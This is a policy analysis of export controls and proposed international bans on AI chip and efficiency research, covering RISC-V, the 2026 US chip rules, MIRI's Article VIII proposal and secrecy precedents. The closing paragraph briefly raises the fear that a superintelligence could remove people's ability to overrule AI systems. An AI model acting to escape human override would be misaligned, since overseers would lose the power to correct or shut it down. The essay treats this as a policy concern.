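Two kinds of published code remain under the EAR. The first is some encryption software, unless it meets further conditions. The second is files posted online that someone can load directly into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or gun frame. The firearms rule is the closer precedent for a kernel because it applies to ready-to-use code and not to descriptions. But unlike a kernel, a gun file makes one dangerous object that the law already controls.

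### A paper, a compiler and a student

Suppose a university team designs an accelerator that multiplies 4-bit numbers more efficiently. The team can submit a paper about the design to a conference in Japan and post it online without a licence, although a chip built to the same design might need one. BIS used to include questions and answers about such cases in its regulations. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), an author needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors, wherever she works, unless her employer or sponsor restricts publication. An engineer at NVIDIA can therefore publish on the same terms as a professor, if NVIDIA agrees.

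A group that publishes the source code of a compiler for AI chips on a public website needs no licence, whoever downloads it. This is why nobody had to approve the path from TVM, which American researchers developed, to TileLang and Huawei's chips. But if a maintainer wrote a special version for Huawei and didn't plan to publish it, she would probably need a licence, because providing it would be an ordinary export to a company on the Entity List.

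Commercial chip-design software doesn't qualify as published either. The American company Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty to exporting chip-design software and hardware without a licence, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, and the penalties and forfeitures came to about $140 million.

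The third case is an unpublished chip design that a professor shows to a foreign student in her laboratory. If the design came from the laboratory's own research and the team is free to publish it and intends to, she needs no licence. University of North Florida's *Exclusions & Exemptions from Export Controls* confirms that the exclusions apply to deemed exports too. If a company lent her the design in confidence, it is under the EAR, and she has to check how the control list classifies it and which country the student comes from. BIS has sometimes exempted deemed exports from its licence requirements for AI chips, but older controls on processor technology may still apply.

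Whether the EAR apply can also change during a project. If the professor decides to keep the design secret and found a company, they apply from then on. She might then need a licence to show the student a file he could have seen without one the week before.

A researcher may need permission to show a design to one student but not to publish it to the whole world, including that student's government. This rule makes more sense as a way to protect secrets than as a way to keep knowledge from rivals, since a company's confidential design is valuable to a rival partly because it is confidential. The rule does not address misuse, where the worry is that some methods are dangerous because everyone has them.

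### The RISC-V dispute

An instruction set architecture specifies the instructions a processor can carry out. In RISC-V, for example, a certain pattern of 32 bits is the instruction to add the numbers in two storage slots and put the result in a third. The specification doesn't explain how to build a circuit that does this, or how to make it fast. Two companies can sell very different RISC-V chips that run the same programs.

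Krste Asanovic and his students at Berkeley started RISC-V in 2010 for themselves and their friends. DARPA, which had also helped pay for Brook, later funded the work. In *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry, open-standard designers warn their vision is at risk*, Feng (2026) reported for NPR that companies around the world adopted RISC-V partly because it is free. Most commercial alternatives, such as those from Intel and the British company Arm, require a royalty.

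A foundation in the United States managed the standard at first. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the foundation moved to Switzerland in March 2020, partly to stay out of geopolitics. It is now called RISC-V International. Asanovic told NPR that India, Europe and Japan, as well as China, had worried that the United States would control the technology.

In October 2023, lawmakers from both parties urged the Biden administration to act on RISC-V. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, wanted to require every American person or company to get a licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would pursue legislation if BIS did nothing. A group of 18 lawmakers repeated the demand in November.

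They objected mainly to a loss of leverage. A Western government might be able to block the licence a Chinese company needs to build on Arm's technology, but building on RISC-V requires no such licence.

Calista Redmond, then chief executive of RISC-V International, replied in a blog post that the standard was no different from Ethernet, which lets computers on a network talk to each other. According to Reuters (2023), she argued that North America, Europe and Asia had contributed equally, and that the published standards were not a blueprint for a chip and contained no more information about making one than Arm's did. She also warned that if governments split the standard, companies would duplicate work and sell incompatible products. Redmond was right about what RISC-V contains, but this doesn't answer the lawmakers' objection, because even a specification alone reduces their leverage if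 nobody can withdraw it.

Jack Kang of SiFive, a company that designs RISC-V processors, said restrictions would be "like banning us from working on the internet". Asanovic argues that the US could not control a standard that is already online, and that China would create another if it did. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Kang works for SiFive and Asanovic co-founded it. But even Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who thinks RISC-V is helping Chinese companies innovate faster, opposes a ban and would rather see more American companies develop RISC-V products.

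CSET has two main doubts about controlling RISC-V. First, BIS has no legal authority to stop a Swiss organisation from publishing standards or admitting Chinese members, so its only clear option is to restrict what American companies do there. Second, such restrictions might harm American companies more than Chinese ones. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American firms withdrew from important telecoms standards bodies because Huawei was a member, and BIS had to write an exception so they could return. If American firms withdrew from RISC-V in the same way, Chinese companies would probably keep developing it without them. American start-ups might move abroad, and larger firms might go back to paying for a less suitable design.

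The legal obstacle is serious but probably not absolute. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer who once served in the Commerce Department, told Reuters that governments can regulate open discussion of technology, though they rarely do, and that the existing chip rules might provide a legal basis for it.

Restricting RISC-V would also have little effect on AI for now. Companies that design AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA and AMD, usually use their own instruction sets, and RISC-V competes mainly in general-purpose processors. CSET sees a possible problem later, because BIS doesn't plan to loosen its performance limits and ordinary processors may eventually exceed them. By then, China could have a strong industry that designs such processors without foreign licences.

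In April 2024, the Commerce Department told lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks of China's access to RISC-V and whether it had the authority to address them. Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V* reported that the department also wanted to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups. The same year, the House committee on China asked the government to stop Americans from sharing technology and expertise with Chinese participants in RISC-V standards talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect US Export Control Crackdown on Open Source Tech Consultant Says* (2025).

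### Senator Warner's letter

On 30 September 2025, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who had joined the 2023 appeal, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Warner acknowledged that open-source software had helped American innovation, and that BIS had historically treated most of it as outside the EAR. But he argued that American firms were helping Chinese competitors by building open alternatives to products they would otherwise have to license. He also wrote that Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on RISC-V's board, and that some of them, including Huawei and the processor company Phytium, were on the Entity List.

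The letter widened the dispute to software and networks that AI developers use every day. Warner named the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the PyTorch framework, and the Unified Acceleration Foundation. He also named the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which develops a standard for connecting the computers in a large cluster. All three had admitted leading Chinese firms as members, and some had let them help run the organisation.

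He asked BIS to consider using its deemed-export authority when American firms contribute to projects that companies on the Entity List help govern. He also wanted BIS to identify important open-source and standards organisations and advise American companies on whether to join them and use their technology.

It isn't clear how the deemed-export proposal would work. If an engineer at Meta writes a change that makes PyTorch fuse two kernels and posts it on the project's public site, the change counts as published, and BIS can't regulate it under the present rules. BIS could more easily regulate private exchanges, such as a closed committee's discussions of unpublished drafts. To cover public contributions as well, it would have to narrow the exclusion for published information, and Meta could then challenge the rule as a restriction on speech.

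Even if the rule survived, Huawei could still download PyTorch. In practice, the rule would make projects choose between their American contributors and their Chinese board members. That could address Warner's concern about Chinese influence over shared tools, but it would hardly reduce China's access to them and wouldn't affect misuse by criminals.

BIS appears to have done nothing about RISC-V or PyTorch since. Miller & Chevalier's review of the agency's main actions from January 2025 to June 2026 lists no measure on either, or on open-source software more broadly, and the new chip rules of November 2026 deal with other matters. This inaction may not be deliberate, as Miller & Chevalier says the agency issued relatively few rules in this period, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

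### Chip controls in late 2026

The controls on chips have changed several times in the same period. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on exporting chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. It previously refused licences by default, but now considers applications case by case if the chip is below limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 does up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

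| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Under 21,000 | Under 6,500 | |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The law firm Covington (2026) lists the other conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips. For each chip model, the total processing performance it sends to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. For example, if it had shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, it could export up to 200,000 to China. Chips made abroad presumably also incur a 25% tariff when they enter the US for testing. China may itself limit the effect of the change, because its government reportedly told companies that it would approve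 H200 imports only in special cases, such as for universities.

BIS then tightened other parts of the rules, making clear on 31 May 2026 that Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China also need a licence for advanced chips. A chip industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips might have reached such subsidiaries over the previous year, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026).

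A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold is roughly equal to 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined TPP of about 2.7 times the threshold.

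The limit also applies to linked data centres that work as one, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between sites. A foreign data centre that starts renting computing power to Chinese companies after receiving the chips must apply for permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

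TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance, so software doesn't affect it. A Chinese company that rents chips just below the limit can get more work from them with a better kernel, without anyone needing a new licence.

The November rule does cover some information. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this includes related software and technology. The rule also affects designers of new accelerators. A factory needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the chips' designer. Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without approval will face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). They may still publish their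 designs, but they may have trouble getting the chips made.

At the same time, BIS removed its most direct control on the results of AI research. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for exporting the parameters of some of the most advanced closed models. BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, and the November rule formally abolished it. The remaining controls apply mostly to chips, access to chips and the machines that make them. According to CFG's policy brief *Double-edged tech*, this emphasis is practical because governments can trace and manage physical hardware, while people can share data and algorithms effortlessly.

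### Europe and China

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation also exempts published work and other information in the public domain, as well as software generally available to the public. It exempts basic scientific research too, but defines it more narrowly than the US defines fundamental research. A 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, quotes the definition as research "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

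By that test, much systems research isn't basic. FlashAttention, for instance, had a practical aim from the start. In the US, its unpublished drafts would qualify as fundamental research because the researchers meant to publish them. In the EU, the researchers would have to rely on the public-domain exemption, which applies only after release, or on the control list not mentioning attention kernels. The difference matters more for a chip prototype, whose design is more likely to be on the list.

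SIPRI finds that people apply the European exemption inconsistently. Official guidance suggests using technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a proven product). Levels 1 and 2 are usually exempt, while a prototype that works in a laboratory is at about level 4. SIPRI thinks the scale will become less useful as European governments fund more research that has both civilian and military uses from the start, because even very early work may then have a military purpose.

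Universities have also struggled to apply the rules, and Héau (2025) warns that new research-security requirements could make this harder. Start-ups founded by researchers are even harder for licensing officials to find and advise. In June 2026, the European Commission (2026) began evaluating the whole regulation and planned to consult companies and research institutes.

China has more to gain from open technology because it can't count on buying the closed kind. Warner's letter cites a Reuters report from March 2025 that the Chinese government was planning a policy to promote RISC-V chips nationwide. Huawei executives have called RISC-V a pillar of China's progress in chips. DeepSeek and Huawei took the same open approach to AI software with the programming tools they released in 2026. The results so far are uneven. Wu Wei, who heads a RISC-V group in Beijing, told NPR that many of the Chinese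 companies in the field are immature and disappear when their investors' money runs out.

China's government supports openness where openness reduces its dependence on foreign suppliers, but it also keeps its own catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. American support for openness in 1985 also rested partly on national interest, because the United States led in most fields of research and expected to gain the most from open exchange.

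### How oversight of biology differs

US officials treat some life-science research differently. Under a policy that began in 2012, federally funded researchers needed a review if they worked with any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and expected the work to have one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily or a vaccine stop working. Their institution assessed the risks and agreed with the funder on how to reduce them, which could mean changing the experiment or how the researchers reported it. The government broadened the policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

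A biology review can take place before the experiment, even if every researcher is American and nobody plans to send anything abroad. Export officials ask who will receive a product or a secret, and have no authority over a paper once it is public. The American biology rules also define dual use more broadly than export law does, including harm to public health, crops, animals and the environment.

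No US agency seems to require a comparable review of computing research. Funders and conferences use security checks and ethics questions, but these are much looser, and none depends on a list of worrying computing experiments. Such a list would be hard to write. A biosafety committee can recognise a listed virus in a proposal, but the computing equivalent might be a method that makes training ten times cheaper, which researchers can't identify until they have built and tested it. The 2024 biology policy did encourage institutions to watch for computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens, but it did not cover research that makes all models cheaper to run.

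## Should some hardware and efficiency research be restricted?

No government appears to restrict research simply because it makes AI cheaper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the most explicit proposal to do so, as part of an international halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. States would ban some research on chips and training methods, and would also ban teaching or publishing it. The proposal makes sense for someone who thinks superintelligence could well kill everyone and that the US and China would cooperate to prevent it. It would do little to prevent misuse of models that people can already download.

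### What Article VIII would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for MIRI, proposes that a coalition led by the US and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3's training run, at 3.7 × 10^24 operations, would have been prohibited. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, are about what a well-funded university laboratory has.

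Article VIII of the agreement restricts some research. An earlier draft, *Article VIII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists five restricted categories. The November 2025 paper lists four, some of them narrower.

| Earlier draft | November 2025 paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods for creating frontier models, including ones that make AI more efficient to develop or use | Only training methods that would greatly raise general capabilities or greatly cut the computing needed | Training with 4-bit numbers |
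| Decentralised training, and training methods for consumer hardware | Decentralised training that could avoid monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the limits | DiLoCo |
| Kinds of AI other than machine learning | No separate category, but the article still covers work that leads towards superintelligence | AI modelled on the brain |
| Better manufacturing of AI chips or their parts | The same | Denser stacked memory |
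| Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same | A successor to NVIDIA's Rubin |

The change in wording could affect which systems research is covered. DeepSeek's compressed KV cache makes a model cheaper to run, so the earlier draft would cover it, but the later one might not. It's unclear whether the later draft covers FlashAttention, which made training between 15% faster and 3.5 times as fast, because that draft doesn't define how large a saving has to be.

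Officials from the member states would sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if they let the officials monitor and review it. Nobody could do "banned" work, and states could not help anyone do it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying chips. The list is wide in order to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in another to operate chips in a third. Each state would also set penalties and provide a secure way for people to report banned discoveries they made by accident. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

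### Why a limit on computing leads to a limit on research

A limit on training becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22, the level below which nobody monitors training, in 4.2 years. The same drop would take about ten years at the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small models, and just over one year at MIRI's own later estimate of 60-fold. Officials could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they conclude that a lasting limit on training also needs a limit on research.

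Small clusters would become a problem sooner. The largest cluster that could stay outside a monitored site has 16 H100s, and at 40% utilisation it would take five years to train a model with 10^24 operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the cluster's owner could secretly train an equally good model in under seven months.

Better chips make the limit cheaper to break and easier to break in secret, although a run still needs the same number of operations. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the cost of the computing power of 16 H100s will fall from $500,000 to about $68,000 in five years. More efficient chips also use less electricity, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find.

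Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could weaken the limits before officials could adjust them. AI that doesn't use today's neural networks might need far fewer chips from the start.

### What the argument assumes

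The case for a ban depends most on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues expect companies to build it before anyone knows how to give it goals compatible with human survival, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey is evidence that many researchers share the worry, but it can't establish how likely such an outcome is. Someone who puts the risk far lower, or expects smaller accidents to give enough warning, has little reason to accept a research ban that might last decades.

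The argument also depends on methods continuing to improve while training runs stay small. Some would, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most of the gains since 2012 appear only in large runs, so a limit on training would by itself make many advances less useful and harder to test. Better training text is a separate problem, because Patel and Han found that it saved more computing than better recipes did, and Article VIII doesn't mention it. In later work on enforcement, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers restricting data too, but expects that an agreement would struggle to define what counts as an improvement.

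Finally, states would have to cooperate, because a country that restricted research by itself would mostly move the work abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the US could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that the US and China could pause together for perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

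Even two rivals willing to cooperate might not do so for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which neither country trains better models but computing capacity still doubles every six months. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips. The stronger country would then have less time to respond, so both would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if it were half as expensive. The scenario is invented, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how long a real pause would last.

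Banning chip research would only partly slow this growth in computing. When capacity doubles every six months, a 49% yearly gain in price-performance accounts for a little over a quarter of the doublings, and buying more chips accounts for the rest. The draft agreement would also let the coalition cap the number of AI chips that companies make each year, which would probably slow growth more.

### What earlier secrecy laws achieved

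Scher and colleagues draw on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material "restricted data". Under what lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine, such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private company, unless officials release it. A second act, in 1954, let companies use some of the information to build a civilian nuclear industry.

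The law probably discouraged disclosure. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the government rarely prosecuted anyone but that the few cases were an important deterrent. Still, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only three years after the law passed. Secrecy may have delayed other countries for longer, but they also needed enriched uranium or plutonium, so it is hard to know how much of the delay secrecy caused.

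According to the same review, nuclear secrecy was feasible because one good design could replace years of experiments, officials could recognise sensitive numbers such as the critical mass of plutonium, and a bomb required large plants that were hard to hide. Software has none of these features. Several teams are usually working on the same speed-up, and a kernel that helps train a dangerous model looks the same as one that helps train a harmless model. Chip manufacturing is more like the nuclear case, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and their factories are enormous.

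In 1979, the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case as moot after a newspaper printed similar information. The lawsuit delayed publication by some months. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the right to free speech. An efficient training method would be even harder to contain than the article, because anyone who obtained the code could use it without building a weapons plant.

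A third precedent is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets US officials forbid a patent applicant from publishing or using an invention. They have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography, but it spread anyway. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. A practical method followed in 1978, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann later gave away encryption software online. Businesses also needed encryption for internet commerce, and demand for cheaper AI is at least as strong.

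Secrecy orders affect only people who apply for patents. They could delay some new chip designs, because chip companies often want patents, but they would not stop a programmer from posting a kernel online.

### The cost to other computing

Most people who benefit from cheaper computing have nothing to do with superintelligence. If the price-performance of AI chips stopped improving for ten years instead of rising by 49% a year, a hospital or climate laboratory would then get about 1/54 as much computing per dollar as it otherwise would. Scher and colleagues hope that a ban would do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that it might have to be fairly broad within the field.

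Their exemption for specific applications only partly solves this. A drug company could keep working with existing chips and methods, but nobody could design a faster AI chip for it, because others could use the same chip to train a general model. A ban on improving chip manufacturing would be especially hard to confine to AI, since factories use some of the same processes to make phone chips.

The restrictions could also slow research on AI safety, much of which requires experiments on capable models. Scher and colleagues accept that more capable models would be more likely to solve the safety problem, but argue that creating them adds to the risk of catastrophe. They want a long pause to give people time to be careful. Their position is reasonable if safety researchers can make progress with today's models. Otherwise, a long pause would improve safety much less than its supporters expect.

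### Deciding what counts

Even specialists struggle to predict which speed-ups will matter. NVIDIA's random rounding drew on a nine-year-old paper that few reviewers would have recognised as a step towards training frontier models in 4-bit numbers. A rule broad enough to catch papers like that would also stop a lot of harmless work.

After the November paper appeared, a reader suggested banning any system that other researchers could copy into a different field and use successfully. This rule would help separate general AI from a program that only predicts protein shapes, but it would also ban almost every good compiler or kernel. The team conceded in reply that it did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. Scher's 2026 paper also leaves the question open and covers only how governments could check compliance once they had decided what to restrict.

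The draft agreement handles the uncertainty by letting officials revise the categories. The field changes so fast that they will probably have to revise them often, but this makes the rule less predictable. A doctoral student might spend three years on a new way to connect chips and then learn that officials had moved it from controlled to banned.

### Finding hidden research

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants, resident auditors and software that reviews researchers' code. Checking is difficult mainly because much of this research needs little hardware. An analysis he cites found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half of what the draft agreement allows outside monitored sites, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find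 every cluster that small.

Governments could check chip research more easily. Three companies supply most of the important chip-design software and could refuse to serve banned projects. Manufacturers can see much of each design. Inspectors could also take finished chips apart to see whether performance had improved.

For software, one of Scher's better ideas is to review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and reject any method that wasn't already known. A hidden team might still discover a faster method but couldn't use it on the largest clusters. The check would fail if the team had its own large hidden cluster, or if the method was so efficient that a small one was enough.

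The history of biological weapons shows the risk of relying on promises. The 1972 convention banning them provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a programme with tens of thousands of staff for two decades, according to *Restricting Dangerous Research*. A hidden AI project could be far smaller, and it might need few people once AI systems can do most of the research, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

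A ban can be useful without stopping everyone. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though neither figure is based on data.

Progress would probably slow by less than effort falls, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. Suppose effort falls to a tenth of its current level and the pace of progress falls with the square root of effort, as Gan assumes for computing used in research. Methods would still improve about 1.4-fold a year, and a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 after 13 years instead of 4.2. That is a long delay, but Scher and colleagues want an agreement that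 could last for decades, so officials would still have to lower the limits from time to time.

### Free speech and government power

A ban on publishing algorithms would face the legal obstacles that stopped the US government from controlling encryption code. An international agreement wouldn't remove them, because the US Constitution takes precedence over treaties. The government would have a stronger case if it could show that a particular method brought a catastrophe closer, but few efficiency papers could be tied to one.

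Funding is easier to restrict than speech. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by restricting funding and publication. A funding pause would stop many university projects, but not those at NVIDIA or DeepSeek, which pay for their own research.

The ban would also give governments a lot of power over researchers. Scher warns that officials could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A secret state project would benefit from the ban, because outsiders could no longer publish the methods it was using.

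Supporters reply that the present course concentrates power more than restrictions would. Scher and colleagues fear that between one and ten people might control a superintelligence if someone managed to build one that followed orders. They propose narrow legal powers and supervision by several countries as safeguards. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also on the book's website, adds that a ban need not be very invasive today, because building a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, but would be much more invasive if a laptop were enough.

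This is a good argument for acting early on large clusters. It is a weaker argument for restricting research, because half of the methods in the analysis Scher cites did not need a large cluster. Officials would therefore have to watch people as well as data centres.

### Overseeing only the largest developers

Governments could instead let methods spread and focus their rules on the few companies at the frontier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that a rule based on a fixed level of capability covers more developers as costs fall, and might someday cover individuals. By 2024, for example, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than OpenAI used for GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. A rule that applied only to the most capable models at any given time could keep covering just a handful of companies.

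Regulators would need to know who was conducting the largest training runs and be able to inspect them. *Plan A*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines such inspections with open research. As Gan describes it, the US and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, would pause in 2035 once AI had reached the level of top human experts, and would resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and developers would train models only in audited clusters. Research would be transparent, so each country could see what the other had discovered.

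Transparency avoids many of the problems with a publication ban, but it gives every outsider the new methods. Overseeing only the leading developers fails when a smaller developer later reaches the same dangerous capability but is by then too far behind the frontier for the rule to apply. It also fails if a leading company publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend combining this oversight with other protections.

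### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Defenders can fix software flaws in the time before others catch up with the leading models. For this to work, companies need to give defenders early access, which Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage, and to release new models in stages. Defenders also need to act quickly. If attackers can download an equivalent model after four months, a hospital that takes two years to replace vulnerable equipment is exposed for 20 months.

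Some threats may favour attackers no matter how early defenders are warned. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually prevails, as it might in computer security, they expect a period when AI systems can attack infrastructure that nobody has yet secured.

Societal adaptation is a broader approach that tries to reduce the harm from a capability without changing who has it. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a second person to approve access to sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones can make the stolen information less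 useful.

The same approach works for larger threats. Hospitals can keep backup power in case of an attack on the electricity grid, and cities can practise restarting the grid. These measures help against any attacker, including one who uses a model nobody knew about. They also don't require anyone to decide which kernels are too dangerous to publish.

Adaptation requires people to identify a threat, choose a response, put it into practice and check whether it works. This takes money and capable institutions. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI changes faster than that, and efficiency research leaves less time to adapt because it makes each capability cheaper sooner.

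Adaptation also fails when a single mistake can't be undone. For AI systems that take over important decisions, Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval and giving government agencies the power to remove harmful systems. Both measures work only if people can still overrule the AI. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they expect superintelligence to take that ability away.
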